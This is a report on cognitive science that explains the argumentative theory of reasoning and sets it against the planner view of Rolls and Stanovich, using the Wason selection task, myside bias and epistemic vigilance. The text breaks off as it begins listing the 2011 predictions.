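# The argumentative theory of reasoning and whether reasoning serves the individual

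## The question and the ideas it needs

The argumentative theory of reasoning is the hypothesis that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly because it let them persuade one another and judge one another's attempts at persuasion. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed it in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). An older and more familiar view is that reasoning helps the person who does it to know more and choose better.

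Suppose a woman is offered a job in another city. Before she replies, she lists the reasons for going and the reasons for staying. She may be working out what to do, or she may have wanted the job since the interview and be preparing reasons to give her partner, her present employer and herself. *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), by the social psychologist Robert Zajonc, describes a real case of this sort. The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth was deciding whether to move to another university and was filling in a balance sheet of the kind that Irving Janis, a researcher on decision making, had devised. Halfway through, by her own account, she noticed that it was "not coming out right" and that she would have to find some pluses for the other side.

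Her remark can be read in two ways. She may have already made up her mind and wanted the sheet to support her choice. Or she may have learned from the "wrong" result that she had a preference she hadn't managed to put into either column, and knowing this helped her choose. An anecdote cannot show which reading is right, and neither can the finished list, since someone looking for the best choice and someone preparing a defence might write down exactly the same items.

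### Inferences, reasons and arguments

Mercier and Sperber use the word *inference* broadly, for any process that produces a new mental representation, such as a belief or an expectation, from earlier ones. A woman who hears a key in the door and expects her husband has made an inference. So has someone who wants coffee, believes there is none in the house and plans to go out for some. Neither needs to have thought about it consciously, and inference in this sense also occurs in perception and in the control of movement. The inclusion of plans matters for the later dispute because, if making a plan is a kind of inference and inference need not be conscious, a good deal of planning could happen without any reasoning in the narrower sense.

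That narrower sense is *explicit reasoning*, conscious thought in which a person attends to the reasons for a conclusion as well as to the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber call it "reasoning" and see no evidence of it in other animals or in children who cannot yet speak. Other researchers use "reasoning" for every kind of inference, so they attribute it to infants and animals too. This disagreement is largely about a word, so it helps to keep the longer name.

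A *reason* is a consideration that someone takes to count in favour of a conclusion, as a higher salary counts in favour of accepting a job. An *argument* sets out one or more reasons, its premises, together with the conclusion they support. Mercier and Sperber, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, think it is a serious mistake to treat an argument as just an inference put into words. An inference is a process that takes place in someone's head over time. Each step is a mental state causing the next, and the conclusion is whatever results. An argument is a representation, which a person can write down and give to somebody else. Its steps are logical, because one statement can support another even if nobody has ever inferred the second from the first.

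People can find an argument convincing even if it isn't why they believe its conclusion. For example, most people find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" a convincing argument for their own existence, yet hardly anyone came to believe they exist because of it. They had always believed it and had never looked for a reason.

The list of pros and cons has the same gap. Suppose the woman leaned towards the job because her interviewer reminded her of a teacher she had loved. That resemblance was a causal step in her inference, but she listed only the better salary and the shorter journey to her parents. Her list may be a good argument for taking the job, but it is a poor account of how she reached her decision. She could not easily correct that account by introspection if Mercier and Sperber are right that people are aware of the results of their inferences but never of the process that produces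 them.

### What a trait evolved for

In this debate, to ask what reasoning is for is to ask about its *evolved function*. A trait's evolved function is the effect that explains why natural selection produced and kept the trait. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

A trait can have several functions, one of which may be its main function. Mercier and Sperber give the example of the human foot, whose functions include both walking and running. Humans stand with the whole sole on the ground, heel included, and this posture suits walking better than running. Mercier and Sperber regard this as strong evidence that walking is the foot's main function. The evidence comes from comparing how well the foot's present form suits each use, so it doesn't depend on having observed how feet evolved. They want to study reasoning in the same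 way, by looking at what people do well and badly when they reason and asking which function would lead us to expect that pattern. Their claim is only about reasoning's main function, and they do not deny that reasoning has other useful effects or that some of these helped it to evolve.

People can use a trait for something it did not evolve to do. Feet did not evolve for driving, for example, but drivers use them to work the pedals. Biologists call this *exaptation*, the use of a trait for something other than what it was first selected for. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term in 1982. Feathers are the textbook case, since they probably kept small dinosaurs warm long before any animal flew with them. Once flight became advantageous, natural selection reshaped feathers for flying, so the new use became a function too.

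The same could have happened to reasoning. It may have evolved for arguing and now help people choose a pension, or it may have evolved for planning hunts and now help people win court cases. So evidence that reasoning is useful for some purpose does not by itself show that it evolved for that purpose. Someone can accept the argumentative theory in full and still write lists of pros and cons without contradicting it.

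The idea that reasoning "serves the individual" is also ambiguous, because natural selection favours whatever gets more copies of a gene into later generations, and that need not be good for the animal that carries the gene. The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), borrows two terms from the biologist Richard Dawkins: genes are *replicators*, which make copies of themselves, and organisms are the *vehicles* that carry them. The "interests" of genes is shorthand for the outcomes that lead to more copies of them, whereas people have interests in the ordinary sense of wanting things. Getting what they want often spreads their genes too, because, as the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), genes mostly influence behaviour by specifying what an animal finds rewarding or punishing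 and leaving the means open. But people can also get what they want without spreading their genes, and Prospect's *what drives the human*, a review of Stanovich's book, gives the example of contraception. Sex is pleasant because, among people's ancestors, the pleasure led to offspring. A couple who use contraception have the pleasure without the offspring, which may suit them well but does nothing to spread their genes.

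### The Wason selection task

Much of the evidence about explicit reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. The experimenter lays four cards on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states a rule about these four cards: if one side of a card shows a vowel, the number on its other side is even. The participant has to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

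The correct answer is E and 7, because only these cards could have a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other. Only that combination would break the rule, since a rule of the form "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

| Card | What the other side could be | Could it break the rule? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | an even or an odd number | Yes, if the number is odd | Yes |
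| K | an even or an odd number | No, the rule covers only vowels | No |
| 4 | a vowel or a consonant | No, either letter is allowed | No |
| 7 | a vowel or a consonant | Yes, if the letter is a vowel | Yes |

Turning over the 4 cannot show whether the rule is true, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number. People are tempted to choose it because finding a vowel would feel like confirmation. A vowel behind the 7 would prove the rule false, but that card is easy to overlook because the rule does not mention odd numbers. Most people who try the puzzle alone get it wrong, typically by choosing cards that the rule mentions.

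Someone who picks the 4 may be trying to confirm the rule, or may simply be picking the cards that the rule mentions. An experimenter can tell which by comparing the original task with a variant that Mercier and Sperber discuss, from work by the psychologist Jonathan Evans. The cards stay the same, but the rule becomes "if there is a vowel on one side, there is *not* an even number on the other." A card with a vowel and an even number would break this rule, so the right cards to turn are E and 4. A participant who picks what the rule mentions will choose E and 4 under both rules, which is wrong under the original and right under the variant. A participant who is trying to confirm the rule should drop the 4 under the variant and take the 7 instead.

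The puzzle is also useful to both sides of the debate because one person can prove the answer to another, and solving it takes no special knowledge. A participant who has chosen E and 4 already has everything needed to discover the mistake. The question is whether the participant will use further thought to check the choice or to defend it.

### Myside bias and motivated reasoning

*Myside bias* is the tendency to look for reasons that support one's own view and for reasons against opposing views. In 2011 Mercier and Sperber still called it by its usual name, confirmation bias, which psychologists define as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. The newer name is better because people don't try to confirm every claim they consider. Someone who hears a claim she thinks is false will look for ways to refute it, and in doing so she still favours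 her own view.

People show myside bias when they look for reasons and find them all on one side. Failing to look for contrary evidence is not enough. Mercier and Sperber give the example of a man who believes his keys are in his trousers because he remembers putting them there. He checks the trousers without first searching his jacket to try to prove himself wrong. He is sensibly relying on his memory, and he has not done any reasoning that could be biased. Similarly, a participant in the selection task who picks the 4 because the rule mentions even numbers may not have reasoned at all. She shows myside bias if she then spends a minute thinking up reasons for having picked it and none for doubting it.

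*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning directed toward a conclusion that the reasoner already wants to reach. Mercier and Sperber quote Benjamin Franklin, who remarked that being reasonable lets people find or invent a justification for anything they want to do. Unlike a wishful thinker, who believes something merely because it would be nice, a motivated reasoner needs a reason, such as a flaw in an unwelcome study or an exception that covers the present case. If she can't find one, she may well give up the conclusion. She is usually unaware that she is reasoning this way. A lawyer can deliberately build a case for a client, but Mercier and Sperber regard this as the exception.

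The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A student who is convinced that she failed an exam, but hopes that she passed, may go over the paper in her mind and recall only the questions she got wrong. She shows the bias because she is collecting reasons for her own view, even though she wants that view to be false.

### The two answers

Rolls, Stanovich and others hold, in differing forms, that explicit reasoning works out multi-step plans that can serve a person's own long-term interests, sometimes against the rewards that genes have set. For convenience, this report calls that the *planner view*. According to the *argumentative theory*, explicit reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments they offer. Mercier and Sperber later added justifying oneself to these functions.

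The planner view is a claim about what reasoning can do for a person, and the argumentative theory is a claim about why reasoning evolved, so both may be true. This report first describes the planner view, then the argumentative theory and the positions between them. After that, it covers where they conflict and the experiments that bear on each point: where myside bias appears, how groups compare with people working alone, and whether deliberation improves a person's own choices. The last case is the written reasoning of language models, which comes from training rather than evolution.

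## The view that explicit reasoning plans for the individual

Edmund Rolls gives the planner view its most detailed form in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, and he begins with emotion. He defines a reward as anything an animal will work to get, and a punisher as anything it will try to escape or avoid. Emotions are the states produced when rewards and punishers arrive, stop or fail to arrive. Praise makes a person happy, and a fast-approaching bus frightens her. If she misses a reward she expected, she may be angry if she can do something about it and sad if she can't. Rolls thinks genes directly specify about a hundred rewards and punishers, including sweet tastes, pain and acceptance by a group. Animals learn others by association. For example, the sight of a fruit becomes attractive because a sweet taste has followed it.

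Genes can also specify actions, as when chickens peck at small grains. But fixing a response to every stimulus that matters would take a lot of genetic information, and the animal couldn't adapt when its surroundings changed. If genes specify only that sweetness is pleasant, an animal can learn to climb a tree for fruit, and a person can learn to buy it in a shop. The relative strengths of the rewards must be suitable, so that a very thirsty animal will leave its food to drink. At any moment, the animal pursues the option whose rewards most outweigh its drawbacks. Rolls (2019), in *Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making*, adds that it can do this without thinking about either.

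Behaviour can be directed at a goal without any reasoning. To test whether an animal is acting for a goal, experimenters feed it a particular food until it no longer wants it. If the animal then stops working for that food at once, it was acting for the goal, and if it carries on, it was acting from habit. Rolls (2017), in *Evolution of the Emotional Brain*, assigns both habits and this simple kind of goal-seeking to brain systems that work implicitly. He contrasts these systems with a route through the brain's language areas, which people use to plan many steps ahead.

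### Plans made of "if … then" steps

A person who plans by reasoning links many "if … then" statements into a plan. The woman with the job offer might think that if she accepts, her partner will have to look for work in the new city, and that if he finds it, they can afford a larger flat. If he doesn't, they will live on one salary.

Rolls argues that such a plan needs syntax, a way of combining symbols so that each keeps its own role. "If Ann leaves, Ben will apply for her job" and "if Ben leaves, Ann will apply for his job" involve the same people and the same kinds of events, but they call for different preparations. A planner must track who does what at each step. Language has this kind of structure, so Rolls infers that the brain's language systems take part in planning. The planner must also hold several steps in short-term memory, preferably in the right order. The prefrontal cortex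 supports this kind of memory, which may partly explain why damage to it impairs planning.

A plan of this kind lets a person deal with a situation that she has never met before and will never meet again. She can also put off a reward, or work first for a small one that will help her get a larger one later. The emotional route tends towards the largest immediate reward, so Rolls expects it to conflict often with explicit planning. His example is the choice between taking what is on offer now and investing in a relationship or group that may bring benefits for years.

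Rolls thinks the emotional route is better when people have to react fast or when a decision involves too many factors for them to handle explicitly. In his view, reasoning is most useful when the emotional route keeps leading to mistakes. He adds that a person would do well to check regularly how her habits and impulses are working out, since otherwise she would benefit less from being able to plan.

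He also thinks that plans can change how rewarding things feel. In one of his group's experiments, participants smelled the same cheese-like odour labelled either "Cheddar cheese" or "Body odor". They rated it as more pleasant with the cheese label, and activity in brain areas that represent reward value differed in the same way. This is good evidence that words can influence reward, but weaker evidence that plans can, because reading a label is much easier than, say, coming to dislike cigarettes because one has decided to stop smoking.

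Plans also fail, and a failure does not show which step was wrong. Suppose the woman moves and is unhappy a year later. She may have misjudged the work, the rents or her partner's prospects, and she would need to change different things in each case. Rolls calls this a credit assignment problem. To solve it, she has to think about the plan itself, find the faulty step and correct it. This is *higher-order syntactic thought*. It is higher-order because it is about other thoughts, and it needs syntax because the plan it examines has syntax. Rolls allows that it need not be based on human language. He also proposes, as a hypothesis, that whatever this system processes becomes conscious.

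Someone who reviews a plan in this way asks why she expected each step to work, which at least resembles attending to reasons. But Rolls may not mean the same thing by "reasoning" as Mercier and Sperber do.

### The selfish phenotype

According to Rolls, the emotional route leads a person to pursue goals that have tended to spread her genes, while the reasoning route lets her choose a course that is good for her even if it does nothing for her genes. In that case, he says, reasoning serves the interests of the "selfish phenotype", the individual organism as distinct from its genes. His example is someone who decides not to have children and to devote herself to science, medicine, music or literature.

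Rolls's example of the musician shows a conflict between her interests and the spread of her genes, but it doesn't show that reasoning supplies goals of its own. She presumably enjoys music, and on Rolls's own theory her enjoyment depends, directly or through learning, on rewards that genes specify. He also proposes that gene-specified goals feel pleasant or unpleasant within the reasoning system, and that this helps keep the two routes from diverging too far. So she may have used reasoning to choose among gene-specified rewards and arrange them over a lifetime, in a way that happens to leave no descendants.

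Natural selection would not favour an ability because it led people to leave fewer descendants. Rolls therefore says that reasoning presumably evolved because long-term planning was, at least sometimes, good for the genes, and that choices that help no gene in the body were an "unforeseen consequence". Selection kept an ability that helped the genes on the whole, and people can use that same ability to plan a hunt or a childless career. In Rolls's account, then, planning that helps the genes is part of the evolved function of reasoning, and the selfish phenotype is a side effect.

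Rolls argues that natural selection limits this side effect. If people too often reasoned their way to choices that served only themselves, their genes would not last over the generations. He concludes that the arrangement is stable only if the two routes are about equally strong, so that each sometimes prevails. When they are closely matched, random variation in the firing of neurons can determine which one prevails, and the same person may decide differently on two occasions with the same evidence. If reasoning began to dominate, selection would favour people with stronger emotions, which would make the two routes about equal again.

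This argument limits how much reasoning can reduce reproduction, but the two systems need not be equally strong to stay within that limit. The reduction depends on how often reasoning prevails and how often the reasoned choice harms the genes' interests. A species whose members nearly always followed their plans could do very well if most of those plans were about food, shelter and children. Rolls partly recognises this when he says that the interests of the two systems should not be too far apart. His claim that they are roughly equal in strength is a conjecture, and he does not support it by measuring the strength of either system.

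### Stanovich's rebellion

Keith Stanovich reaches a similar position by studying reasoning errors. Like many psychologists, he distinguishes two kinds of thinking, often called System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe a family of theories in which System 1 belongs to an "old mind" that resembles the minds of other animals, and System 2 belongs to a "new mind" that evolved recently and is distinctively human.

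Stanovich explains the difference between System 1 and System 2 in the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*. System 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run whenever something triggers them. They include emotional reactions and skills practised until they became automatic. The defining feature of System 2 is *decoupling*, the ability to keep one's representation of an imagined situation separate from one's representation of the real one. A child pretending that a banana is a telephone does this, as does an adult imagining life in another city. Decoupling takes effort, and Stanovich suggests that the effort is itself useful, since an animal that entered imagined worlds too easily would lose track of the real one.

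Stanovich explains why genes would build anything so independent by comparing brains on a short leash with brains on a long one. A bacterium's genes can specify fairly exactly what it does in each circumstance. Engineers cannot control a Mars rover so closely because their signals take too long to arrive, so they give it general goals and the flexibility to pursue them. Long-lived animals in complicated surroundings need similar flexibility because their genes cannot specify a response to every situation. As human ancestors' problems grew more complex, hardwired responses were no longer enough, and a general-purpose analytic system evolved alongside those responses. People can use that system to notice when an impulse is pushing them towards something that, on reflection, they don't want.

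Stanovich and West (2000) hypothesise in *Individual differences in reasoning* that System 1 closely tracks whatever makes genes more likely to spread, whereas System 2 is "primarily a control system focused on the interests of the whole person". They stress that the two usually agree. A person who walks round a table without thinking gets where she wants to go by using abilities that helped her ancestors survive. But if someone loves chess, System 2 helps her pursue it even though it does nothing for her genes.

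Their evidence comes from comparing people who give different answers to the same puzzle. In one study, they used three versions of Wason's selection task and looked up the participants' scores on the SAT, an American university admission test. One version had a rule that described what happens, and the other two had rules about what people must do, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average SAT scores, in standard deviations.

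| Version of the task | Correct answers | Mean SAT, correct | Mean SAT, incorrect | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination (what happens) | 17 of 214 | 1,270 | 1,187 | 0.82 |
| Drinking age (what people must do) | 143 of 215 | 1,206 | 1,170 | 0.35 |
| Sears (what people must do) | 127 of 214 | 1,198 | 1,189 | 0.09 |

Stanovich and West explain the pattern by whether the two systems conflict. When the rule concerns what people must do, both systems lead to the right answer, so analytic ability matters little. In the descriptive version, System 1 leads people to pick the cards the rule mentions, and only those who override that response turn the right ones.

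Stanovich and West found the same thing with a puzzle about Linda, a fictional woman with a history of concern for social justice. Of 150 participants, about 81 per cent rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which it cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Those who made this error scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT than those who avoided it. Stanovich and West accept that the error may come from a sensible habit of conversation, since a listener who hears both descriptions may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. They treat such conversational skills as part of System 1 and describe System 2 as "asocial", which is nearly the opposite of what the argumentative theory would suggest.

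These results show that people who do well on one test of abstract thinking tend to do well on others, at least when an easy wrong answer is available. But a participant gains nothing personally by turning over the right card, so the results do not show that the correct answer serves anyone's interests. To connect test performance to people's interests, Stanovich and West argue that modern societies increasingly reward people who can set context aside, and they say that their results bear on rational interpretation only in a "very restricted sense".

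### Where Stanovich and Rolls differ

Stanovich wants people to respond to the conflict with a "robot's rebellion", a set of evolutionary insights and reforms in thinking that would let them go beyond the interests of their genes and set their own goals. Rolls describes a balance that natural selection maintains, and he doesn't urge anyone to upset it. He expects conflict often, while Stanovich and West think that System 2 may need to override System 1 in only a "tiny minority" of cases, though sometimes important ones.

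Stanovich also worries about a second kind of replicator, the *meme*, Dawkins's word for an idea or practice that spreads by being copied from person to person. A belief can spread because it is catchy or hard to disprove, even if it is false and does its holder no good. Someone who planned skilfully to serve such a belief would not benefit. So in Beautiful Minds Stanovich says that people must also use System 2 to examine their goals, asking whether they want to have the desires they do. Rolls's higher-order thought mainly repairs a plan, whereas Stanovich's reflection may lead someone to give up the plan's aim. This partly answers the question about the musician, since she could ask whether music is worth devoting her life to, even if she did not choose to enjoy it.

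Stanovich and Rolls also describe the origin of reasoning differently. In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, the psychologists David Over and Jonathan Evans (2001) take Stanovich and West to hold that the main function of System 2 is to help people reach their own goals, and they ask how it could then have evolved. If "function" means evolved function, the objection is a good one, because selection cannot have favoured serving the person at the genes' expense. Stanovich can reply that genes keep us on a "long leash", meaning that they spread by building flexible planners, which sometimes pursue goals that don't help the genes spread. But then his account of the origin is the same as Rolls's, and "the interests of the whole person" describes what System 2 does now.

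### Reasoning as a check on intuition

Both versions rest on the familiar view that people reason to know more and decide better. Mercier and Sperber trace this view to Descartes, who tried to rebuild his beliefs by accepting only what he could not doubt, and they also find it in modern work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and by Evans and Over. According to Mascarenhas (2019), they call it the "intellectualist" view in their later book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017).

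In the modern version of this view, intuition supplies a quick answer and reasoning checks it. For example, a participant in the selection task who is drawn to the 4 card can stop to ask what could be on its back and correct herself. This account does not depend on selfish genes, so someone could accept it and still reject everything Rolls and Stanovich say about conflicting interests.

This view also does not imply that intuition is usually wrong. In *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, Evans calls it "simply wrong" to blame biases on fast thinking and credit correct answers to slow thinking. Stanovich agrees that most of what System 1 produces is rational. He points out that someone trained in statistics may see the right answer to a problem at once because she has practised the relevant rule until it became automatic.

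### What a person thinking alone should be able to do

If the planner view is right, people should be able to benefit from reasoning even when they are alone. The benefit should be greatest when a choice involves several steps or a delayed reward, and when a quick reaction would mislead them. Stanovich and West give the example of a gifted school musician who arrives at university and finds many others as good as she is. Her confidence was reasonable at school. If she thinks about her new situation, she should, without anyone having to persuade her, lower her estimate of her chances of a career in music and perhaps change her course of study.

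A person planning for herself should also look for weaknesses in her plans, because she will suffer if they fail. Rolls's account supports this self-criticism most directly after a failure, when she has to find the faulty step. She should also do it before she acts, because mistakes are easier to correct in a plan than after she has carried it out.

The view is compatible with people reasoning badly about some things. Rolls thinks that the human brain is not naturally good at logic, so it doesn't surprise him when someone fails an abstract puzzle. He also doesn't treat every reason that people give as part of a plan. When someone has chosen by the emotional route, he says, her explanation may be a confabulation, a plausible story that she makes up afterwards and sincerely believes. The woman's list of reasons for taking the job could be a confabulation too.

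Myside bias is harder for this view to accommodate. Limited memory and weak logic should lead to mistakes that sometimes favour a person's first idea and sometimes count against it. A planner who reliably finds reasons for what she already thinks will miss the faults she most needs to find. Stanovich regards this bias as a serious problem, and he reports in Beautiful Minds that it is unrelated to intelligence, unlike most of the biases he has studied. He also finds that someone who shows it strongly on one subject may not show it on another, and that some beliefs provoke much more of it than others. He explains this by saying that memes differ in how well they resist contrary ideas, so the bias depends mainly on which beliefs a person has picked up.

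## The view that reasoning evolved for argument

Myside bias is hard to explain on the planner view, but Mercier and Sperber treat it as a clue that reasoning evolved for argument, because someone who has to convince another person needs reasons for her own side.

Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can correct a mistaken intuition or help a person in a new situation, but they doubt that these occasional benefits explain why humans have it. Reasoning takes effort and causes its own mistakes. When people reason about a conclusion they have already reached by intuition, they tend to justify it rather than correct it. Evans and Over had suggested that conscious reasoning lets people deal with novelty and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber answer that this describes learning in general. They focus instead on a problem that humans face to an unusual degree, which is their dependence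 on what others tell them.

### Why listeners need to be careful

Communication lasts only if it benefits both speakers and listeners. If listening usually harmed listeners, they would stop, and speakers would have no reason to speak. But Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener and may do so better with a falsehood. Their interests can coincide, as when parents teach their own children, but often they don't. Honest mistakes matter less, because other people are wrong no more often than the listener is, and they know things she doesn't.

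Some animal signals guarantee their own honesty. A deer needs strength to grow and carry large antlers, so the antlers are good evidence of strength. Speech seldom offers this guarantee. Saying "I am not mute" proves itself true, but saying "there is no lion by the river" takes the same effort whether or not there is a lion. Listeners therefore need *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mental mechanisms for checking speakers and messages to avoid being misinformed.

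A vigilant listener may still trust people a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare her to someone walking down a crowded street. People can pass close to strangers without worrying about collisions because everyone watches where the others are going. They watch more closely only when somebody seems absent-minded or aggressive.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found evidence instead that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it, if at all, only afterwards. Their participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Uri Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with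 statements that are informative even when false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. The comparison is good evidence that people check messages when the answer matters to them, but it doesn't show how they came to have that ability.

### Checking the speaker and checking the message

A listener can check the speaker or the message. In *trust calibration*, she uses signs of competence and goodwill to decide how much to trust the speaker. Three-year-olds already consider competence, and children learn to distrust ill-intentioned informants in stages between three and six. In *coherence checking*, the listener compares what she has just heard with what she already believes.

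Coherence checking takes little effort, because understanding a remark already brings related beliefs to mind. Suppose Lucy mentions that Gil is 22. Her listener thinks Gil is a doctor and knows that doctors train for many years, so she notices the conflict without looking for it. She must either trust Lucy less or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. She will probably make whichever change disturbs her other beliefs least.

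These checks keep out some true messages as well as false ones. In the 2016 review *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier imagines that Sarah plans to take subway line A and Martin tells her to take line B. If she trusts her own knowledge of the route more than she trusts him, she will ignore him. If line A is closed, her caution will make her late, and Martin will have failed to convince her of something they both wanted her to know.

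Martin does better if he says that line A wasn't working that morning. Sarah has no reason to doubt this, and once she accepts it, her other beliefs give her reason not to take line A. She still has to trust him about the breakdown, but his argument replaces a claim she was inclined to reject with one she is willing to accept.

A speaker can also use what the listener already knows. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she just says so. She replies that Steve has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself without connecting them to a girlfriend. Once he makes the connection, he will find it harder to accept that the visits are happening and still be sure that Steve is single.

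In both cases, the speaker shows the listener that accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting both. Mercier and Sperber call this an "honest display" strategy because the listener can inspect the argument for herself. A speaker may still offer a bad argument and hope that nobody notices.

### How arguing could have evolved

In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2011) asks readers to imagine two ancestors who cannot reason. If they disagree about a hunt, for example, neither has any way to change the other's mind, so being able to argue would help them both.

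It is less obvious how arguing could have started. Producing arguments is useful only if listeners can judge them, but listeners have no use for that ability until someone argues. Coherence checking offers a solution because listeners could have used it to filter what they heard before anyone argued. Speakers could then have begun to point out how their claims fitted with what listeners believed. This would have favoured listeners who could tell good arguments from bad ones, which would have favoured better arguers. Mercier and Sperber describe the result, at least in some cultures, as a kind of arms race.

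Mercier and Sperber admit that archaeologists can hardly find evidence of early arguments, but anthropologists have often seen people argue in small-scale societies. Those observations make the theory more plausible, but they don't show that reasoning evolved for argument, because people whose reasoning evolved for planning would presumably argue about their plans too. The case for the theory therefore depends on how people reason today.

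### Intuitions about reasons

Many psychologists contrast reasoning with intuition, as Stanovich does in distinguishing System 2 from System 1. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning depends on a kind of intuition. In their view, the mind has many specialised mechanisms for inference, such as those for judging how far away an object is or whether something is safe to eat. Another deals with reasons. When a person considers a premise and a conclusion, it gives her an intuition about how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. As with any other inference, she is aware only of the result.

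Suppose the woman with the job offer argues that she should accept because she has debts and the new salary is higher. If someone asks why a higher salary would help, she can say that she would have money left over each month, and then explain why that matters. But at some point she must simply see that one thing supports another, because if every step needed a further argument, she could never finish even a short argument.

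In Mercier and Sperber's view, some parts of reasoning can be conscious, such as deciding to accept a conclusion, linking several steps into a longer argument or putting the argument to someone else. These activities are what people usually mean by reasoning, and each relies on intuitions about which steps are good.

Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, apply this account to mathematics. A student who understands a new proof must see that each step follows, so she must already have been able to make those inferences. She learns from the proof which steps to take and in what order. With practice, a connection that once took several steps may come to seem obvious, and she can then use it as a single step in a harder proof.

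The account also explains how a specialised mechanism could let people reason about any subject. The mechanism deals only with how reasons support conclusions, but the reasons can concern debts, prime numbers or someone's trips to New York. Mercier and Sperber call this "virtual domain generality". The ability to understand other people's minds is similarly specialised, yet the beliefs people attribute to one another can be about anything.

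None of this shows whether reasoning evolved for argument. People also judge reasons when they plan. A woman planning her move, for example, needs to judge whether her partner finding work is a good reason to expect that they can afford a larger flat. Mercier and Sperber say they test their claim about function without relying on a particular mechanism, so the claim about function and the claim about mechanism could each be right without the other.

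### Why people should be biased speakers and fair listeners

The theory makes different predictions about producing arguments and evaluating them. Mercier explains these predictions with the example of Sarah and Martin, who are choosing an apartment. Sarah prefers one in Soho, and Martin prefers one in Brooklyn. Martin won't persuade her by listing the attractions of Soho, so he should mostly think of reasons for Brooklyn and against Soho. Myside bias, the tendency to find reasons for one's own side, is therefore an advantage for someone trying to persuade.

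Sarah has a different task when she listens. Martin could talk her into anything if she accepted every argument, but she would miss useful facts, such as the lower rent in Brooklyn, if she rejected them all. She does best by demanding good arguments and accepting them even when she dislikes the conclusion or distrusts the speaker. Mercier therefore expects people to be more objective when they evaluate other people's arguments than when they produce their own.

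The theory depends on listeners' objectivity as much as on speakers' bias. Mercier and Sperber argued that it would make no evolutionary sense if audiences could not tell good arguments from bad ones, because speakers would then gain nothing by offering good ones. They were replying to some commentators who took them to mean that reasoning is only for persuading and has nothing to do with truth.

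If people evaluate arguments in this way, it shouldn't matter who offers them. A competent reader finds a mathematical proof equally convincing whether its author is honest or dishonest. In one study that Mercier and Sperber describe as preliminary, participants read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their ratings. Outside the laboratory, a listener may put less effort into understanding someone she doesn't respect. She may also hide what she thinks, as when an employee praises a boss's foolish argument or a member of a political party publicly rejects an argument that privately troubles her.

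Sarah is not a neutral judge, however, because she already wants the Soho apartment. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that people defending an opinion often look for ways to rebut the other side's arguments. They classify this as producing arguments, so they expect it to be biased. The distinction makes sense, but it makes the claim about fair listening harder to test. Whenever someone unfairly dismisses an argument, a defender of the theory can say that she was producing counterarguments instead of evaluating what she heard. A good test would have to distinguish the two activities without relying on the bias itself.

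### Dividing the work in a group

Biased speakers can save one another work if they are also fair listeners. Suppose four colleagues each favour a different solution to a problem. If each looked for reasons for and against every solution, they would carry out 32 searches in total. If each looked only for reasons supporting her own solution, they would carry out four and then listen to one another's cases. Mercier and Sperber call this a *division of cognitive labour*. It saves effort as long as judging an argument is easier than finding one. It also takes advantage of people often knowing most about the solution they favour.

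This works only if the colleagues disagree, all want the right answer and can change their minds. They may succeed even if nobody starts with the right answer, because they can reject four bad solutions and look for a fifth. If they already agree, they may keep adding reasons that nobody examines and end up with more extreme views than they started with.

Like-minded groups can avoid this if they still have something to disagree about. Mercier and Sperber give the example of twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. They shared an ultimate goal and might have pushed one another towards demanding the immediate freeing of all slaves, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead, they concentrated on ending the slave trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest that disagreement about the best means kept their discussions useful. This is one possible explanation of a case chosen with hindsight,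 so it illustrates the idea but is a weak test of it.

Mercier generalises from these examples, expecting reasoning to work better when people spend more time judging others' arguments and less time only producing their own. How they divide their time depends on how much they talk with others and how much disagreement there is.

| Situation | Little conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinks alone | With one strong opinion, she finds support for it and accepts weak reasons. | With conflicting intuitions, she favours the one for which she finds most arguments. |
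| A person receives an argument but cannot discuss it | If the argument is too weak to trouble her, she thinks of objections and may become surer of her view. | If it is strong enough, she moves towards its conclusion. |
| People discuss a question together | If they agree, they collect unexamined reasons and may become more extreme. | If they disagree, the best-defended opinion, usually the best one available, gains influence. |

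A division of labour benefits the group, but Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved because it helped individuals persuade others and avoid being misled, not because it helped groups. *The enduring enigma of reason*, a commentary on their book, disputes the claim that reasoning must be an adaptation of individuals rather than groups.

### The predictions of 2011

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber set out several predictions:

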